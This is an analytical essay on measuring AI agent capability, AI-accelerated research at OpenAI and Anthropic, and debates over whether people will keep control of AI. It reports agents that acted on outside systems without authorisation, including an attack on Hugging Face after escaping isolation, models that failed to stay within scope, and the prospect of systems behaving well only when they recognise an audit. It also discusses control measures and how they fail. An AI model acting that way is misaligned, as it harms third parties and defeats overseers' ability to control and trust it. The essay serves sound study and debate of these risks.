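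Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give b ≈ 0.58, which implies that the model would succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. Because its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, tasks must be much shorter for the model to succeed more reliably. To reach 95%, they would have to be about two minutes long.

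### From 30 seconds to 16 hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of METR's estimates in round numbers. The table adds the figure for Opus 4.5 and the one Anthropic quotes for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
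| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The estimates come from slightly different versions of the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) redid the estimates for 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 it grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. It is much harder to tell whether growth sped up again in 2026, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. A true value of 5 hours would mean the horizon had doubled about every eight months since GPT-5, while 66 hours would mean about every six weeks.

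The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To estimate the upper part of the curve, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it had few left. METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. "At least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit, and it is unknown how much higher the real figure might be.

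In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he thinks people had no good reason to panic over this result. He points out that a model can reach the end of the scale at 50% success and still have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. He is right that a 50% horizon is weak evidence of reliability, but an unreliable agent can still replace a lot of human work if its failures are easy to spot. A programmer whose tests catch every bad attempt can just run the agent again, while someone who has to read 2,000 lines to check an attempt may save no time.

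Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more broadly, drawing partly on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, the agent never has to deal with other agents, resources are seldom tight, and a single mistake is rarely disastrous. He also argues that METR timed too few people, drawn from too narrow a group. He concludes that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because a rise from minutes to hours on similar tasks is a large improvement in some ability. But his criticisms are a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can do a day and a half of anyone's job.

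### Real tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has since published success rates for the tasks its own researchers give to agents. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November subtitled "The jagged frontier", the company estimates how often agents completed them without help:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
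| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is close to an intervention rate. In March people had to help with, redo or abandon about 77 of every 100 tasks in the shorter group, and by October about 54. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. The figures could also understate the improvement, if researchers gave agents harder work as they came to trust them.

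The rates are far below what a reader of METR's chart might expect. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives an October 50% horizon of a little over two hours, which is shorter than the one METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025. The same rough fit gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The curve is fitted to only two points, so the fit can't show whether the curve is the right shape.

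The technology writer Ramez Naam emphasizes this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for vague instructions and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google, which has published a similar chart. He says METR-style estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, but those estimates are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure, although Mythos Preview is an older model from another company.

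Some of the gap was predictable. METR measures how long tasks take a generally skilled programmer, but someone who already knows the code might finish up to ten times faster, so a two-hour task at OpenAI is probably harder than a two-hour task in METR's tests. Naam's comparison is still a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark horizons as hours of real work.

OpenAI's agents also did much better at some tasks than others. They succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems, which run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. A researcher might reasonably leave an agent to monitor a training run overnight but still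 write most of the inference code with it, step by step.

People also supplied most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the researchers who worked on the first and largest stage of training credited every central idea to a person. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. The researchers were assigning credit for their own work, so they may have overstated people's share a little. Infobae reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

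### What "leads" and "research intern" mean

Both companies have also published measures of how much research AI now does. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, as of August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised all of this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. If the ratings are right, the change over six months is remarkable. But the share of work that Claude leads may account for much more or much less than 26% of the progress. For example, an agent might run 50 routine experiments while a person does the smaller but more important work of deciding which results to believe.

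In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Over half of the agents' successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range still needed a person to intervene. According to OpenAI's report, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

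Because that definition uses the word "can", a system that sometimes finishes a three-day task meets it, even if it fails at most half-day tasks when left alone. Human interns need about that much help too, so the name is fair, but it describes shared control. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would presumably need much less help.

Both measures are self-reported, and both companies have mixed incentives. A high figure impresses investors but also invites regulation.

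### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Staff surveys give much larger numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model in autumn 2026 estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

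There are good reasons to doubt such answers. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk, citing its small sample, its coarse questions, its framing, and earlier research showing that people calibrate such estimates badly. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research judged a claimed fourfold gain, taken literally, very unlikely. Anthropic would have to value having its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

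OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without, each is about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate relies on guesses about a hypothetical trade, and a team would presumably give up its least useful members first, but having to say what they would give up may make people answer more carefully.

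METR then tried to measure the effect on progress itself by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff from mid-August to late October 2026. It found that scores on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. People remained in control of the research and mostly used the models as assistants, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

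A 12-fold gain for individuals and a 1.9-fold gain for the company can both be roughly true. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and doesn't change the rest, the whole job takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 ≈ 0.54 of the old time, which makes it about 1.85 times as fast. People may also be overestimating their gains. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, think rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR's finding about compute, since companies also spend on staff and data.

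Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but it supports the same secrecy that serves Anthropic's commercial interests. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

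In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic, its host, that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

Whether these gains compound into an intelligence explosion depends on much more than their present size.

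### Tests with a human baseline

The clearest outside tests give agents a research problem and compare their results with what people achieve. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the speedrun to find the budget at which agents stop being better value than people.

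METR estimated from interviews and an AI model's analysis that people need about 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, people would gain about 4% for $10,000. The best agent was better value than a person only on budgets below about $3,300.

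This is a harder test than most because the easy improvements had already been made. The cost of the human work is very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many were not very original.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both case studies. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that an agent can complete every step of a project and still produce research that an expert won't accept. Reproducing finished research is much easier for AI agents. On CORE-Bench, which supplies a published paper's code and data and asks a model to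 replicate its results, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly full marks 15 months later, according to Anthropic.

### When checking takes longer than writing

Human review is now the slowest step in writing software at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a process you don't speed up limits how much faster the whole process can get.

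Suppose a change to a program used to take six hours to write and four to review. If an agent writes it in half an hour, the total falls from 10 hours to 4.5, and review rises from 40% of the time to 89%. Even if the agent wrote instantly, review would still take four hours, so the work could go only 2.5 times as fast. Once reviewers are busy all day, a faster agent only means that more changes wait for review.

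A company can then let code wait, hire more reviewers, use AI to review AI, or check less. The last two are tempting, and they reduce the human share of control without anyone deciding that people are no longer needed. They may be reasonable for some code. A mistake in the colour of a button matters less than one in the software that limits what an agent can access, so a company could review the button code lightly and the access software line by line.

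A careful reviewer also has to find errors in work that looks finished. TechRadar reports that such work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. Like a person overriding a chess engine, the reviewer helps only if she catches more mistakes than she introduces. She also gets less practice at writing code as the agents write more of it.

The number of agents makes close supervision harder still. According to Infobae, by October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agents per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. If a working day is eight hours, that is about 46 agent-hours. A researcher who spent eight hours only watching them could give each agent-hour about ten and a half minutes. At busy times, two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once. Someone running that many agents can't sensibly approve every command,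 so she is at best on the loop, and much of the time nobody is watching the agents work.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI agents from several companies acted on outside systems without authorisation, and the companies responded by stopping some of their own work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

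After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR, which was inside Anthropic during those weeks, found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

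OpenAI said it would end its September pause only when it was confident of its additional safeguards. The work seems to have restarted, at least in part. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents was 62% higher in October than in September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. These facts don't show exactly when the pause ended or which safeguards allowed it to end. The time OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. Much of the increase came after the July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

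People still had authority over these systems in that they could stop training runs, withdraw access and cancel a release, and their orders took effect. The pauses are weaker evidence that people could stop a system that tries to prevent its own shutdown. They also depended on companies being willing to lose time to their competitors, because no regulator ordered them, whereas California's freeway ban didn't depend on Waymo's agreement.

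Human authority over agents also depends on finding out in time what they are doing. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed incidents that dated back to April. An order to stop may work within minutes, but OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that there was something to stop. Companies could usefully publish this delay for every incident, alongside their figures for how much work agents do alone.

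## The argument that people will stay in control

Companies could still stop their AI agents in 2026, but researchers disagree about whether people can keep that ability as AI improves. Ken Goldberg expects people to stay involved because he thinks mixed groups of people and machines make the best decisions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will keep control because societies adopt technology slowly and have many ways to restrain it.

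### Goldberg's multiplicity

In the World Economic Forum's *Will machines make better decisions than humans?* (2015), Goldberg proposes replacing the idea of the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass people, with "multiplicity". He predicts that the best decisions will come from diverse groups of people working with diverse groups of machines, with the people asking the important questions and the machines helping to answer them.

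His main support is ensemble learning, the study of how groups of programs reach decisions together. Suppose three programs each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote gets

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the answers right. If a person who is right 60% of the time replaces one of the programs, the vote is right 83.2% of the time. The mixed group still beats each of its members, as Goldberg would expect, but the three programs do better without her. So the argument favours diversity more than it favours people. It gives a reason to include people only when they know something the programs don't, or when the programs tend to make the same mistakes.

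The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that some companies already build forecasting systems that combine language models from different firms. The models research parts of a question and then debate the answer. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that advanced models can also formulate their own questions about the future. He sells such forecasts, so he has an interest in the claim. Even if he is right, somebody still has to decide which questions matter.

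Goldberg gives no date for multiplicity and doesn't say how much people must contribute for it to count. A Waymo agent who answers one question in a thousand miles and a 1X operator who folds every shirt would both qualify. A testable version of the idea would be that removing the people from a mixed group makes its decisions worse. This was probably true in chess for about 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, but then it stopped being true. Goldberg also doesn't say who in the group has the authority to stop the others. His idea describes quite well how people and machines work together in 2026, but it gives little reason to expect the arrangement to last.

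Goldberg explains the lack of home robots with Moravec's paradox, the observation that robots easily do some jobs people find hard, such as precise welding, but find it very hard to clear a table. Not all sceptics of the singularity accept this reasoning. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists a January 2026 essay by Narayanan whose subtitle calls the paradox "neither true nor useful".

### AI as a normal technology

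Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, and Kapoor make a much more detailed case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they expect people and organisations to stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

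They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They leave out military AI, where an enemy can take advantage of caution, and they decline to predict what comes after the world they describe. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they summarize their thesis as a causal chain. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, rather than when they develop it, so people can step in at many points along the way.

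### Invention, products and adoption

The chain starts with an invention, such as a better language model. Companies then turn the model into products, people use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the first three stages with language models, AI code editors, and people who use those editors to make simple apps. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Electric generators spread for nearly 40 years before they made factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

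Safety concerns slow adoption further. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had done well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so its test results partly reflected suspicions doctors already had. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss why such flaws take time to remove. Developers have to wait for failures in the real world, and people may not want to be test subjects.

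Work has mostly changed at the pace expected under this premise. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, which now uses more than 250 AI models, has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%. Software is the hardest case for the premise because programmers took up AI so quickly, but Narayanan says the number of employed software engineers is still growing.

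Slow adoption is much less reassuring about deliberate harm. Thompson (2026) discusses the essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, say he agrees with them about jobs but disagrees about risk. He thinks AI's dangerous abilities emerge in ways that even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling certain models. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their reply that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

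They reject his remedy on other grounds. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the techniques behind AI are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months. They would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning defences spread across society, such as finding software flaws before attackers do and screening orders for materials that could go into biological weapons. Their case against relying on restrictions is good. But they also say that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and if rivals catch up within months, defenders have only months to prepare.

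### Power without permission

Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a loss of control in two steps. A more capable AI first gains power through its capability, then uses that power against people's wishes. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make the system's goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what a system can access. A mediocre program with permission to make payments from a bank account can do more damage than a brilliant one with no network connection and no money.

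The distinction between capability and power is useful. A driverless lift, for example, does all the work but has no authority. The two are harder to separate in AI agents, because an agent that can't open files, run code or spend money isn't much use. Agents can also gain access that nobody meant them to have. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, but they reached the internet.

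A system could also gain power by persuading someone who already has it, such as the engineer who sets its permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI will be much easier if the worry about superhuman persuasion is unfounded, so their prediction about persuasion supports much of the rest of their case.

### AI compared with people who use AI

They also argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They accept that chess is an exception, in which a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, and attribute this to speed. They say speed matters little in most work. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people control the rest.

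The claim is trivially true in one sense, because a person with an AI can always copy its answer and do no worse than the AI alone. But the results that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed suggest that people often do worse in practice. The claim is therefore about what skilled users could achieve, and it's unclear how many users are that skilled.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that few tasks will be like chess, where AI far outperforms people, because in many others trained people already perform close to the best possible level. They give forecasting and persuasion as examples.

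Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that people evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting skill. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor quote this and answer that they never proposed a biological limit. They are comparing AI with trained people who have modern data and tools, and those people can improve too. That is a fair account of what they wrote, but this comparison makes their general claim hard to test, since every advance in AI also improves the people it is compared with. Their forecasting prediction is easier to test because it mentions only "simple automated tools".

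### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple tools.

The reasoning behind this is easiest to see in how forecasters are scored. A common measure, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares the gap between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better. If the evidence really supports a 70% chance of something, a forecaster who gives it a probability f will score, on average,

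0.7 × 0.3 + (0.7 − f)²

The first part, 0.21, comes from chance, so even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21. One who says 60% scores 0.22. If trained people are already this close to the minimum, a perfect machine can beat them only slightly.

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, though its projections suggested that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. Parity here means that the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

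How far this meets the terms of the prediction depends on each term:

- **Geopolitical events.** The Cup's questions were mixed. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* gives examples that include limits on data centres, a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil.
- **Trained people, especially in teams.** Some of the best human forecasters competed, but nobody seems to have matched an AI against a trained team on political questions alone. Telling the Future, whose writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches.
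- **Meaningfully outperform.** Parity doesn't satisfy this. Three of the top five places is more impressive, though it's hard to interpret without knowing how many of the entrants were AI systems.

Profits from betting are even weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but with so many people betting, a few will make very large gains by luck.

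AI may also do worse on conditional forecasts, the questions that matter most to governments. These estimate how one event would change the chance of another, such as how a change of government would affect the risk of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes AI as equal to or better than the best people on ordinary questions. But experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that they thought AI was still worse than the top human forecasters on conditional ones.

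The prediction hasn't clearly failed, but it is much more likely to fail than it was in early 2025. AI has either reached the same limit as people, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or is starting to surpass them. A growing AI lead over the next few tournaments would suggest that it is surpassing them. Telling the Future already counts against part of their reasoning. It calls speed AI's main advantage, because a model can do in half an hour the research that would take the writer a week. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that forecasting was unlike chess because heavy computation wouldn't give AI a decisive advantage in speed.

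### The persuasion prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The largest relevant test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its four experiments, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

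| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

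In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6p and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity.

This easily satisfies the part of the prediction about outperforming trained people, at least in text conversations between strangers. It doesn't satisfy the part about self-interest, so the prediction as written has not been disproved. Changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving up to £1 to a good cause costs very little. Narayanan and Kapoor had already ruled out this kind of evidence in their 2025 essay, where they discuss an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity and point out that people often donate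 voluntarily.

Their reason for making it has held up less well. They thought trained people were close to the best possible performance at persuasion, but the debaters fell far short of it when trying to change policy opinions. Speed mattered here too. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

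The advantage seems to come mostly from the number of factual claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. This is worrying for anyone who has to judge an AI's arguments for its own work. A simple safeguard could be to limit how much and how fast an agent can write to the person who approves its actions.

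Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. But an agent that needs a password or an approval has to persuade someone only once, so the effect does not need to last.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, writes that the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already falsified or soon will be. "Soon" may prove right about forecasting. For persuasion, nobody has yet run the necessary experiment, in which following the persuader's advice would cost participants something they value and bring no good to anyone. Researchers would struggle to get ethical approval for high stakes, though they could let participants earn a modest sum, try to talk them out of it, and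 repay them afterwards.

### Between approving everything and trusting the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor largely give up on having a person approve each of a machine's actions, which is how many people picture human control. In most settings, they write, this removes so much of the benefit of automation that the person becomes "a rubber stamp" or the arrangement loses out to "a less safe solution". The drone operator with three seconds to approve a strike is an example of a rubber stamp. They are almost as doubtful about the opposite approach of training a model to have good goals and then leaving the safety decisions to it.

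They put their hopes in the many methods in between, most of which engineers already use. Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its bills. The company could:

- let the agent pay only approved suppliers, up to £5,000 each, since an agent should have no more access than its job requires
- hold each payment for a day, so that staff can reverse it
- stop all payments automatically if the daily total is three times the usual amount
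- have the agent refer any bill it is unsure about to a person
- audit a random sample of payments each month.

People can have a lot of authority over an AI agent that makes payments, even if nobody approves the ordinary ones, because automatic stops can halt it. Stock exchanges adopted similar stops after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs are thought to have played a part.

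These methods work best when people know in advance what can go wrong. The £5,000 limit gives no protection if the agent can change the list of suppliers. Referral depends on the agent noticing that it is unsure, and Waymo's cars did not notice this when they failed to recognise closed freeway lanes. A system that behaves well only when it recognises an audit could pass every audit.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception of that kind as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and refuse to give a system important work until it has proved reliable at less important work. Sensible organisations adopt any technology in this gradual way, but the approach provides less assurance if models can tell a trial from the real job. Researchers can measure whether models can do so consistently.

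This is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They use the word in an unusual sense, to mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to establish whether it is. They think the risk is similar to that from an asteroid which, in early 2025, astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and better measurements settled the matter. The uncertainty about misalignment is a reason to do the research quickly rather than assume the answer.

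### Does the market punish poor control?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo had a cautious reputation and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and was due to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

Regulators were partly responsible for this, since California took away Cruise's licence. The same is true of Waymo in 2026. Passengers kept booking rides through months of recalls, and the company left the freeways after the state banned it from them. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that the case is unusual because when a car crashes, everyone can see whose car it was. They contrast this with social media, where it is hard to prove what harm a recommendation algorithm has done, and where they think neither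 the market nor the regulators responded well.

This premise is also in some tension with their concession about approval. If a system with human approval can lose to "a less safe solution", then competition sometimes rewards weaker control. Both claims can hold if customers punish the errors they notice but refuse to pay for checks whose benefits they don't notice. A company whose agent keeps deleting its clients' files will lose those clients, but one that cuts its human reviewers from ten to two may gain clients, at least until the remaining reviewers miss a serious error.

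The attack on Hugging Face harmed a company that wasn't using the agents, so OpenAI's customers had little reason to punish OpenAI. Economists call this kind of harm an external cost, and Narayanan and Kapoor usually answer such costs with regulation. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. That change would make the market premise much more plausible, but the premise would then depend on legislators and courts, which haven't yet made the change.

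### Specifying and overseeing

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if machines do more of the tasks, a growing share of human work will be telling the machines what to do and checking that they do it. They compare this with factories, where people once did the manual work and now mostly program, monitor and repair the machines that do it.

Software is the best test so far. Narayanan divides an engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and answering for the result. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he says each takes roughly a third of the time. So even if AI reduced the writing time to nothing, an engineer would work only 1.5 times as fast. He says AI has shortened the writing, but deciding and delivering have expanded to fill the time.

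Mounk objects that this may only reflect the current stage of the technology, and that new companies could organise around AI from the start and need far less human judgement at either end. OpenAI's figures give Narayanan some support for now, since its researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind their models. The figures also show how little oversight each agent may get when a researcher runs several at once.

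The forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives relying on AI for most or all of the big decisions in running a company, and questions whether that is normal. Narayanan could answer that the executive could still ignore the advice. But an executive who can't judge the advice, and whose competitors all follow their AI's advice, would be in command only formally, like the pilots of the 737 MAX.

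### What the authors changed in 2026

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They were more cautious a year later, after the summer's incidents, in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They still think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they now say control is not a solved problem, and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in it.

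They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking, and paid too little attention to harm during development and testing. The last mistake affects the foundation of their argument, because they had reasoned that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during an evaluation, before any customer had adopted anything, so slow adoption offered no protection.

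They also think their continuity hypothesis has held up. Under this hypothesis, dangerous behaviour should show up in small ways before it can do great harm, giving people time to respond. In 2026 agents misbehaved while they were still "incompetent at hiding their traces", and there was a public outcry. These incidents fit the hypothesis, but people can only discuss the incidents they have discovered, so the known cases will always tend to involve agents that were bad at hiding.

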